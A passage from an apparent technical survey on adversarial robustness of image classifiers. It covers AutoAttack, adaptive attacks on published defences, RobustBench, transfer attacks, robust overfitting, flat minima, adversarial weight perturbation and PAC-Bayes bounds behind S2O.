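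**PGD with an automatic step size** uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss and starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. It checks progress at fixed points, the first after step 22 of the standard 100. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far. It also halves the step size when progress has stalled. This version can expose networks that looked robust only because the tester had picked a poor step size.

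**The same attack with a different loss.** Cross-entropy can fail when a network is extremely confident. Take logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first. The network gives that class a probability of 87%, and the gradient is usable. Multiply every logit by 100 and the network makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability is now so close to 1 that a computer working in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a ratio of logit differences:

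−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class. For 5, 3 and 1 this gives −2/4 = −0.5, and for 500, 300 and 100 it gives −200/400, which is again −0.5. Rescaling the logits therefore no longer hides anything. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time and tries the nine with the highest logits.

The **fast adaptive boundary (FAB)** attack searches for the smallest change that flips the label, rather than the change that gives the highest loss within the budget. It uses gradients of the logits, and Croce and Hein report that it works on some networks that mask the gradient of the loss.

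**Square Attack** is a score-based query attack. It tries random changes to the image, keeps those that help the attack, and stops after 5,000 queries. Because it doesn't compute gradients, it can reveal weaknesses in defences that block the other three attacks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, using the same settings throughout. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the figure its developers had obtained with an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised networks, averaging 20 gradients per step, and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all nine.

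Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show why testing a defence with a single attack is not enough. They are Mądry and colleagues' network, the TRADES network, Wang and Zhang's 2019 network, and one that uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero.

| Robust accuracy (%) | PGD training | TRADES | Wang and Zhang | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
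| Reported or earlier figure | 47.04 | 56.43 | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| Automatic PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 55.28 | 69.62 | 39.99 |
| Automatic PGD, logit ratio | 44.28 | 53.10 | 29.73 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 53.45 | 29.10 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 59.43 | 66.77 | 20.44 |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 44.04 | 53.08 | 26.93 | 18.50 |

On the two standard adversarially trained networks, the gradient attacks give roughly similar results. On Wang and Zhang's network, changing the attack's loss lowered robust accuracy by 40 points. FAB left the k-winners-take-all network at its clean accuracy of 79.28%, while random search did better than every gradient attack. Across all the networks tested, the logit-ratio attack was always less than 12 points worse than the best single attack, while the cross-entropy version was 89 points worse in one case.

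Retesting also changed how the defences ranked. Wang and Zhang's network beat Mądry and colleagues' by about 20 points on the reported figures, but trails it by 17 under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein concluded that the most robust networks were all variations on adversarial training, some with additional data.

### One method under three attacks

AVMixup, which Lee, Lee and Yoon proposed in 2020, trains on blends of a clean image and an exaggerated adversarial version of it, with labels softened to match. Its measured robust accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger, from 59.75% under PGD-20 to 49.51% under PGD-100 and 39.7% under AutoAttack.

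Out of 1,000 test images, the network therefore classifies about 598 correctly after 20 steps of PGD and 495 after 100 steps, but only 397 under AutoAttack. A third of the robustness reported under PGD-20 disappears under AutoAttack. About half of this overestimate came from stopping PGD too early. The rest remained after 100 steps, possibly because cross-entropy was a poor objective for the attack, as the results on Wang and Zhang's network suggest.

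For TRADES, increasing PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, and AutoAttack lowered it by about 3 more. PGD-20 therefore overstates the robust accuracy of AVMixup by 20 points and that of TRADES by 3 or 4. Testing two methods with the same attack is not a fair comparison if the attack works much better on one of them. The TRADES results also show that a PGD attack can converge and still miss adversarial examples, since changing the loss lowered accuracy much more than adding steps did.

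### Attacks fitted to the defence

AutoAttack runs with the same settings on every network, whereas a tester designs an adaptive attack after studying a particular defence. By 2020 nearly every paper on a new defence included an attack described as adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and defeated them all with existing techniques. The original testers had the right tools but applied them badly, often by reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence.

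One of the thirteen trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Its inventors reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, using PGD with only ten steps. The retest changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
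| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

In this table, an attack with a correct step size and enough steps removed nearly four fifths of the claimed accuracy without relying on how the defence works.

K-winners-take-all was harder to attack because its inventors had designed it to destroy the gradient. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are among the largest, so the loss stays almost flat over short distances and then jumps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image to smooth out the jumps and recover the overall slope. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network with k-winners-take-all fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, adding it had made adversarial training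 worse.

An attack's strength can depend as much on when it averages as on whether it averages. The defence Mixup Inference blends each incoming image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. The original evaluation ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over the random blends within every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same network without the defence scores 42.5%, so almost all of the apparent benefit came from the weak attack.

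Another defence, which combined several networks, took an exponential and then a logarithm. These operations cancel mathematically, but computing them lost precision and ruined the gradients. Removing this step and switching to a better loss reduced accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20%, and repeated attacks aimed at each wrong class reduced it to below 5%.

The evidence from Tramèr and colleagues concerns the evaluations of these defences, and they were careful not to dismiss the underlying ideas, some version of which might still help. They also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. This limits what AutoAttack can establish.

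### RobustBench's rules and the case of MeanSparse

The organisers of RobustBench restrict which defences they accept, to try to keep that limit from distorting their leaderboard. According to Croce and colleagues, a network must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the image, give the same output each time for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and no standard test handles them reliably. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules introduce a bias, since they may exclude some defences that work.

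Entrants must also have a public paper and share their trained weights, and the organisers run AutoAttack themselves. If anyone finds an attack that lowers the result, the leaderboard shows the new figure beside the AutoAttack score. The software prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. It did so for the k-winners-take-all network, whose accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced this to 7.40%.

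*VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of robustness, but criticises its leaderboard for listing no ordinarily trained networks, so readers cannot see how much clean accuracy each robust network loses. It adds those baselines and finds that the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed but remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

A defence can satisfy the rules, avoid the warning and still receive too high a score. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operator to a network after adversarial training. The operator uses each channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set to block small variations around the mean. If the mean is 2.0 and the blocked band extends 0.1 either way, every value between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2.0. This is meant to remove small adversarial changes. But because the output is constant within the band, gradients vanish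 there, much as they do with rounding.

On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, which uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the operator appears on top of a network that its makers had trained adversarially with 50 million synthetic images:

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

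Measured with AutoAttack, MeanSparse raises robust accuracy by 2.11 points. An attack that combines automatic PGD with BPDA lowers the modified network's accuracy by 2.53 points, leaving it 0.41 points below the original. A newer attack, MALT, lowers the unmodified network's accuracy by only 0.01 points. These results remove the evidence that MeanSparse helps, but they do not prove that it does harm, because the two final figures are upper bounds from different attacks.

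AutoAttack's error on MeanSparse was larger than the improvement of about two points that many papers on adversarial training claim. Its error on the plain network was negligible, which suggests that AutoAttack is most trustworthy when a method changes only how the weights are trained. When a method adds a new component to the network, an AutoAttack score alone is weak evidence of a small gain, even on a respected leaderboard.

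### Attacks written by language-model agents

Writing adaptive attacks takes expert time, so it would help testing if language models could do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects published defences with their original code, along with simpler versions like those a teacher might set as homework. The paper's agent broke 75% of the homework-style defences but only 13% of the real ones. With a stronger language model, the rates were 54% and 21% respectively.

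The ranking of the two systems depends on the set used, and success on tidy exercises was a poor predictor of success on researchers' actual code. The figures date from March 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so these results are a baseline rather than an estimate of what agents can do in late 2026. They also cover only published defences.

### Robust networks as a source of transfer attacks

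Testers often use transfer attacks to check for masked gradients. In Mądry and colleagues' early tests, adversarial images made on a second robust network lowered accuracy far more than those made on an ordinary network.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, studied the effect on ImageNet. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with versions trained normally. For the main transfer test, they made adversarial images on small networks from four families and tested them on larger networks from eight families. The table gives the target networks' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

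| Network used to make the images | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Images from robust networks transferred better to both kinds of target. The difference was largest when the target was robust too, and appeared in both convolutional networks and transformers. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, so they share weaknesses. If so, a company that publishes a robust network gives attackers a good substitute for other companies' robust networks.

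Awad and colleagues' results for ordinary targets conflict with an earlier finding by Croce and colleagues that attacks transferred well between robust networks but poorly from robust networks to ordinary ones. The perturbation budget may explain part of the conflict, because Awad and colleagues allowed changes of 16/255, four times RobustBench's budget for ImageNet.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that such a large change can lower accuracy by damaging the picture, whether or not the networks share a weakness. They recommend a budget of 4/255 and count only images that every network under comparison classifies correctly before the attack. Under these stricter conditions, they still found transfer among adversarially trained classifiers, and far stronger transfer among purifiers, which are defences that clean an image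 before classifying it. An attack made on one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average.

The large budget cannot be the whole explanation for Awad and colleagues' result. In the column for robust targets, both rows use the same targets and budget, yet accuracy differs by 35 points. Images made on robust networks may transfer better because they damage visible shapes more, rather than because the networks share a weakness. Either way, testers who want a demanding transfer attack on an adversarially trained network should make the images on another one.

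### Signs that an evaluation is too weak

Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues describe several warning signs that a reader can often check from a paper's own results:

- A single-step attack fools the network more often than a many-step attack.
- A query or transfer attack does better than the white-box attack. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 80% under its inventors' white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack.
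- Accuracy stays well above chance at an enormous budget. The defence with the cancelling logarithm reported nearly 40% on CIFAR-10 at 0.5, a budget that lets the attacker turn every image the same grey.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- The figure keeps falling with more steps, another step size or repeated attempts, as it did for AVMixup.
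- The supposedly adaptive attack does little better than one that ignores the defence.
- The attacks are all close relatives of PGD, so whatever defeats one of them probably defeats the rest.

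## Overfitting in adversarial training, and the search for flat minima

The final weights from adversarial training are usually less robust than weights from earlier in the same run. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting.

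### The peak and the decline

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. The network classified 56.8% of test images correctly under ten-step PGD soon after the first cut, but only 48.6% by the end of training. In ordinary training, by contrast, test performance usually keeps improving even after the network fits every training image, so people train for as long as they can.

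The same decline appeared on every dataset they tried, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Under an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, the drop on CIFAR-10 was only 2.7 points.

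Because robustness began to decline right after the learning rate fell, Rice and colleagues tried smoother schedules. All of them still led to overfitting and reached a lower peak robustness than the abrupt schedule. Network size did not explain the decline either. Wider networks had higher peak robustness and generally higher final robustness, but all of them lost robustness between the peak and the end of training.

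### What early stopping explains

Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES beat PGD training by almost ten points under PGD-20. Rice and colleagues ran PGD training on the architecture they believed TRADES had used, but with early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch instead of the last. This reached 57.7% robust accuracy under the same attack, slightly above the figure reported for TRADES. When they let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Most of the reported lead therefore came from comparing TRADES near its peak with a PGD-trained network that had trained past its peak.

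Choosing the best epoch by test accuracy can inflate the result, because it uses the test set to make a training decision. Rice and colleagues checked this by holding out 1,000 training images and choosing the epoch on those. With an 18-layer network, the chosen epoch reached 53.1% on the test set, 0.2 points below the best epoch, so the inflation was small in this case.

They then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the same kind of network, tuning each one:

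| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on absolute weights (ℓ1) | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights (ℓ2, or weight decay) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

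None of the remedies gave better robustness at the end of training than early stopping did. Robustness still declined under a weak penalty, while a strong one kept the network from fitting the training images well. Combining early stopping with a penalty, cutout or mixup gained at most 0.4 points over early stopping alone. Only the extra images raised peak robustness substantially, and later researchers have used synthetic images for the same purpose. The final figure with extra images averages over large swings between epochs, so it is weak evidence for or against a steady decline.

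### Adversarial weight perturbation

Early stopping ends training before the network has fully fit its training images. Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, reported that a network stopped near epoch 100 had a robust accuracy of about 60% on those images, some 20 points lower than at epoch 200. They looked for a way to keep training without losing robust accuracy on test images.

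The method is based on the idea that weights at a flat minimum of the training loss should also do well on test images. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. The loss on test images is a slightly different function of the weights, so its minimum is in a slightly different place. This small mismatch should barely raise the test loss if the training minimum is flat, but can raise it a lot if the minimum is sharp.

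Wu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and plotted the adversarial loss as they moved the weights in random directions. The loss surface was flat until robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 103, and it grew sharper afterwards. By the end of training, robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images, a robust generalisation gap of 41 points. Two earlier groups had looked for a link between sharpness and this gap but missed it because they reused adversarial images made for the original weights, which are too weak an attack once the weights have moved.

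Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains the network to keep its loss low when an adversary can change the weights as well as the images:

min over θ of max over v of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ].

Each image gets its own perturbation δ, but a single change v to the weights has to raise the average loss over the whole batch. For every layer l, the change must satisfy ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖. With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 can move by at most 0.1. The limit is relative because layers differ greatly in scale.

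Each training step runs as follows:

1. Make adversarial images with ten steps of PGD against the current weights θ.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch loss with respect to the weights, and move each layer uphill along it, within its limit. The total move is v.
3. Compute the gradient again at θ + v, on the same images.
4. Take the usual downhill step with this second gradient, then subtract v.

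Each step updates θ as usual, but with the gradient from a nearby point where the loss is higher. At the bottom of a narrow minimum, the ordinary gradient is zero, so an ordinary update would leave the weights there. The gradient a short distance away is large, so a step based on it can move the weights out of the minimum. In a wide minimum, the gradient at that distance is still small.

Ten-step PGD training needs eleven forward and eleven backward passes per batch, and AWP adds one of each. Wu and colleagues measured about 8% extra training time. Taking more steps to find the weight perturbation v, or alternating repeatedly between perturbing the images and perturbing the weights, improved results little further.

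On the 18-layer network, AWP raised final robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.4% to 54.7%. In a separate comparison with a smaller γ, it raised the best robust accuracy from 52.8% to 55.4%. The gain is thus about ten points when training runs to the end, but under three with early stopping. This is consistent with *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), which attributes AWP's gain mainly to the suppression of robust overfitting.

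Wide networks on CIFAR-10 show what remains when every method uses its best epoch. RST in the table is TRADES with extra unlabelled images:

| Base method | Clean accuracy, without → with AWP | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.07% → 85.57% | 56.10% → 58.14% | 52.60% → 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% → 85.36% | 56.33% → 59.27% | 53.08% → 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% → 84.43% | 58.56% → 60.68% | 51.10% → 54.23% |
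| RST | 89.69% → 88.25% | 62.60% → 63.73% | 59.53% → 60.05% |

The AutoAttack gains range from 0.5 to 3.1 points. They are credible because AWP adds nothing to the network that could mask gradients. The absolute figures may be slightly high because Wu and colleagues used the test images to pick the best epoch for each attack. The rows without AWP also confirm the lesson about early stopping. Under AutoAttack, PGD training is within half a point of TRADES and ahead of MART, although MART leads both under PGD-20.

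With a weight perturbation of size γ = 0.02, Wu and colleagues obtained their flattest loss surface and smallest gap, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Random perturbations flattened the surface about as much as AWP only at γ = 1, two hundred times the size AWP needed, and at that size the network could no longer fit its training images well.

Wu and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for AWP based on a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on test error for networks with randomly perturbed weights. The bound includes the average rise in loss that the perturbations cause. AWP reduces the worst-case rise, which is at least as large as the average. But the bound can fall without the true error falling, so the argument makes the method reasonable without establishing why it works. Researchers now commonly add AWP to other methods, and Jin and colleagues have combined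 it with S2O.

### Averaging the weights

A cheaper method leaves the training steps alone and keeps a running mean of the weights they produce. After each step, the update is

θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ,

where θ is the current set of weights, θ̄ the running mean and τ a number just below 1. Training continues from θ, and θ̄ is the network that people test and use. With τ = 0.999, the influence of any one set of weights halves about every 693 steps, or 1.8 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. Another version gives all k + 1 sets equal weight: θ̄ ← (kθ̄ + θ)/(k + 1). Either way the main cost is the memory for a second copy of the weights.

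*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) used AutoAttack to measure the effect of weight averaging on an 18-layer network. Averaging raised final robust accuracy from 37.2% to 40.0% and early-stopped accuracy from 45.4% to 47.0%. Most of the overfitting remained, since the drop from early-stopped to final accuracy shrank only from 8.2 points to 7.0. The test used 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise than that, but the early-stopped gain is still weak evidence by itself.

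### The evidence for flat minima

Stutz and colleagues wanted to know whether AWP, weight averaging and other successful methods work because they find flatter minima. They replaced visual inspection of the loss surface with a number, the average rise in robust loss when the weights move at random:

E over v of [ max over δ of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ] − max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

In each layer, the random change v can be up to half the norm of the layer's weights, and the attack is run again on each changed network. A low value means a flat minimum. A worst-case version of the measure uses much smaller changes, chosen to raise the loss.

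Across the networks trained for the study, the average-case measure had a correlation of 0.85 with robust loss on test images. The worst-case measure's correlation was only 0.54, although AWP is designed to reduce worst-case sharpness. Within a single training run, both measures worsened as soon as robust overfitting began. Networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, which used other architectures and training methods, were also flatter and more robust.

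This is good evidence that sharpness and robust overfitting go together. It is weaker evidence that flatness produces robustness, as a selection of their results shows:

| Training method | Average rise in robust loss | Final robust accuracy | Early-stopped robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 1.21 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| With SiLU, a smooth activation function | 1.71 | 40.0% | 46.3% |
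| With weight averaging | 1.28 | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| With AWP | 0.35 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| With extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| With Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat regions | 0.28 | 41.4% | 43.1% |

Entropy-SGD found the flattest minimum in the table, but its early-stopped network was less robust than the early-stopped network from plain PGD training. Weight averaging improved robust accuracy without making the minimum flatter by this measure. Training with extra images and training with AWP led to almost equally flat minima, but their final accuracies differed by more than five points.

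The correlation also involves the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its mistakes. With ten classes, a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. Stutz and colleagues found that when robust loss is above this level, reducing it barely changes the error rate, because the network mostly becomes less confident in its wrong answers. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect overconfidence, which raises the loss and tends to make it more sensitive to changes in the weights.

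AWP comes closest to a direct test of whether flatness helps, since it is designed to flatten the minimum and it raises robust accuracy. But it also keeps the network from fitting its training images as closely. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on training images was 56.9% with AWP and 89.3% without it. Any method that prevented such a close fit might reduce overfitting, whether or not flatness mattered.

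### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) had raised a more basic objection to flatness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged, but it greatly changes most measures of flatness.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. At a = b = 1, adding 0.01 to b raises the loss to 0.0001. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the same change makes ab = 1.1 and raises the loss to 0.01. The second minimum looks a hundred times sharper in that direction, even though the two networks compute the same function and so would classify every image alike.

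Stutz and colleagues observed the same effect in a real network. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue, a standard measure of curvature, was 1,990. Scaling the weights up reduced it to 505 and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, with no change in robustness. They therefore measured weight changes relative to each layer's size, as AWP does. In the example, a 1% change to b raises the loss to 0.0001 at both minima. This answers the part of the objection that concerns rescaling.

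Like rescaling, adding the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer leaves a network's predictions unchanged, because it shifts all the logits equally and softmax depends only on their differences. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that such a shift can make one flatness measure grow without limit. That measure multiplies the size of the last layer's weights by terms for the features and the probabilities. Even switching between two textbook ways of writing the same classifier doubles it on average. Opazo fixes the problem by subtracting the average weight vector first. Stutz and colleagues' measure seems open to a similar problem, since a shift that enlarges the last layer's weights also enlarges the changes the measure allows there.

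### What recent studies add

Even a sound measure of flatness may not predict how well a network does on new images. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) proves that flatness guarantees good results on new data for two-layer ReLU networks in some settings. In others, some of the flattest networks do poorly on new data, though sometimes an algorithm that minimises sharpness still finds one that does well. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that sharp and flat networks can both generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks. These results concern ordinary generalisation, but they undermine the principle that flatter networks generalise better, on which the argument about robustness relies.

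Walter and colleagues (2026) used the flatness of the loss to derive a robustness certificate, a guaranteed safe distance around each image. Opazo found an error in the derivation. The certificate assumes that each image's own gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss, when only the average gradient over the training images has to be zero.

Suppose three training examples have the same input, 1, but two are labelled "yes" and one "no". The best classifier gives "yes" a probability of two thirds. The gradients then cancel on average, but the loss on each example still has a slope. In Opazo's version of this example, moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a "yes" example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the limit given by the certificate's formula. The formula omits the slope and counts only curvature. Flatness limits how fast the slope can change, but an attacker can still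 use the slope that is already there. Trained networks also exceeded the limit. In every case tested on five CIFAR-10 networks, changing the final features by up to 0.3% of their length raised the loss by more than the curvature term alone would allow.

Flatness is also only a local property. According to *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work on a so-called Uncanny Valley found that adversarial examples can themselves lie in flat regions, where the network is confidently wrong and there is no steep slope to reveal the mistake.

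It also matters which loss is flat. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness in single-step training. At twelve points in training around the collapse, the study measured loss and robustness along a straight line from the running mean of the weights to the current weights. The single-step training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the line, while robustness to ten-step PGD fell by 69–77%. This is a different failure from robust overfitting, but it shows that a flat loss under a weak attack does not imply robustness. The averaged weights also stayed robust after the current ones had failed.

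Summary measures such as the trace of the Hessian can hide curvature entirely. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that the trace adds up curvatures with their signs, so 100 in one direction and −100 in another give the same total as a perfectly flat surface.

Together, the studies support treating sharpness as a warning sign during training, but they give little support to the stronger claim that making a minimum flatter will in itself make a network more robust.

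### Explanations still in contention

Research into the cause of this overfitting has turned to the training images. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained four architectures on CIFAR-10, with 60 networks per architecture covering six training methods and ten random seeds. For each architecture, they counted the training images that all 60 networks misclassified under attack when each was at its peak performance. There were 5,217 such images for an 18-layer network, about a tenth of the training set, and 1,559 for a large, wide one. They argue that a network which cannot learn robust features for these images eventually memorises noise in them, and that this worsens its predictions on other images.

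Lee and Chung's evidence comes partly from distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's probabilities instead of the plain labels. A teacher saved at its peak reduced overfitting, while one saved at the end of training made it worse. An uncertain teacher puts less pressure on the student to memorise the hard images. Their proof is more limited, because it assumes a small network that cannot respond at all to the features it would need. Lee and Chung must also explain why Rice and colleagues found overfitting at every width, even though larger networks have far fewer unlearnable images. They could answer that some always remain, but they would need to show that so few are enough to cause overfitting.

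In the thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) also attributes robust overfitting to memorisation, and reports that networks over-memorise particular training patterns in ordinary and catastrophic overfitting too. If so, robust overfitting needs no special mechanism, but we would still have to explain why it does so much more damage than ordinary overfitting.

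A shortage of data is another candidate. Theoretical work has shown that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, and extra images were the one addition that clearly beat early stopping in Rice and colleagues' tests. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved a related result for squared loss: a network that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow must have a robust generalisation gap, provided its output changes slowly enough with the input. The gap is at least

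σ² − (√R + sρ)²,

where σ² is the noise in the labels, R the loss on clean training images, s the steepest rate at which the output can change, and ρ the perturbation budget. With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.09 and sρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.09. With no attacker, ρ is zero and the minimum gap rises to 0.16. The result therefore shows that fitting noise has a price, but it does not explain why the price is higher in adversarial training.

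The training objective may be at fault instead. Robey and colleagues objected that the attack in PGD training raises a loss, whereas a real attacker aims to cause errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, trains networks with an attack aimed directly at errors. It states in one place that this eliminates robust overfitting and in another that it mitigates it. The claim is important enough to test independently. It is also compatible with the explanation from hard images, because cross-entropy generally gives misclassified images more influence on each weight update than correctly classified ones.

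## Penalising correlated weights: the theory and algorithm of S2O

S2O is designed to narrow the robust generalisation gap by changing how a network's weights vary together. Wu and colleagues had used a PAC-Bayes bound to support AWP, whereas Jin and colleagues derived a penalty from such a bound in 2022. Their bound grows when the random noise that the theory adds to the weights is correlated, so they train networks to keep that correlation low. They make five approximations to turn the bound into a usable penalty. The resulting penalty acts on the network's activations, which are the numbers its units output, and only indirectly on the weights.

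### Bounding robust error with noisy weights

A PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on a network's error on new images, based on its error on the training images and how far training has moved its weights. To measure that distance, the analyst first chooses a probability distribution P over weights, called the prior, without looking at the training images. P is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. After training, the analyst adds random noise u to the trained weights θ, which gives a second distribution Q, called the posterior, centred on θ. The distance is the KL divergence KL(Q‖P).

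The version that S2O now builds on comes from Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. It uses the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the correct class first, the margin is 2. An image's robust margin is the smallest margin that any permitted perturbation can produce. Choose a threshold γ above zero (unrelated to the γ in AWP) and let E be the share of the m training images whose robust margin is γ or less. Then, with probability at least 1 − η over the choice of training images,

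robust error ≤ E + 4·√[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(6m/η)) / (m − 1)].

The bound applies to the trained network without noise if, at least half the time, the noise changes every robust margin by less than γ/2, across all possible images and pairs of classes.

With 50,000 training images and η = 0.05, a KL divergence of 500 makes the square-root term 0.41. If 30% of the training images have a robust margin of γ or less, the robust error on new images is then at most 71%. Once the KL divergence passes about 3,100, the term exceeds 1 and the bound is useless, because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

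### The usual assumption: independent noise

Analysts normally add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and give the prior the same σ. The KL divergence is then ‖θ‖²/(2σ²), so more noise tightens the bound, but the condition on the margins limits how much noise they can add.

That condition is harder to check when there is an attacker, because noise in the weights can change the worst perturbation, which can change the margin again. According to Xiao and colleagues, Farnia, Zhang and Tse dealt with this problem in 2018 by assuming that the gradient of the loss with respect to the image never falls below some fixed size. The resulting bound goes to infinity as that size approaches zero.

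Xiao and colleagues removed the assumption with a short argument about minima. Suppose an image's smallest margin over all permitted perturbations is 3, and the noise changes the margin under each fixed perturbation by at most 1. The new smallest margin must lie between 2 and 4, even if a different perturbation now produces it. It is therefore enough to bound the effect of the noise on one fixed input at a time, as in the theory without an attacker. For a fully connected ReLU network with n layers of h units, their bound on the robust error minus E is of the order of

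√[((B + ε)² n² h ln(nh) Φ + ln(nm/η)) / (γ² m)],

where B is the largest Euclidean length of an image and Φ is called the spectral complexity:

Φ = ∏‖Wₗ‖₂² · Σ(‖Wₗ‖_F² / ‖Wₗ‖₂²).

The product and the sum run over the layers' weight matrices Wₗ. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. "Of the order of" means the formula leaves out constant factors.

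### What correlated noise adds

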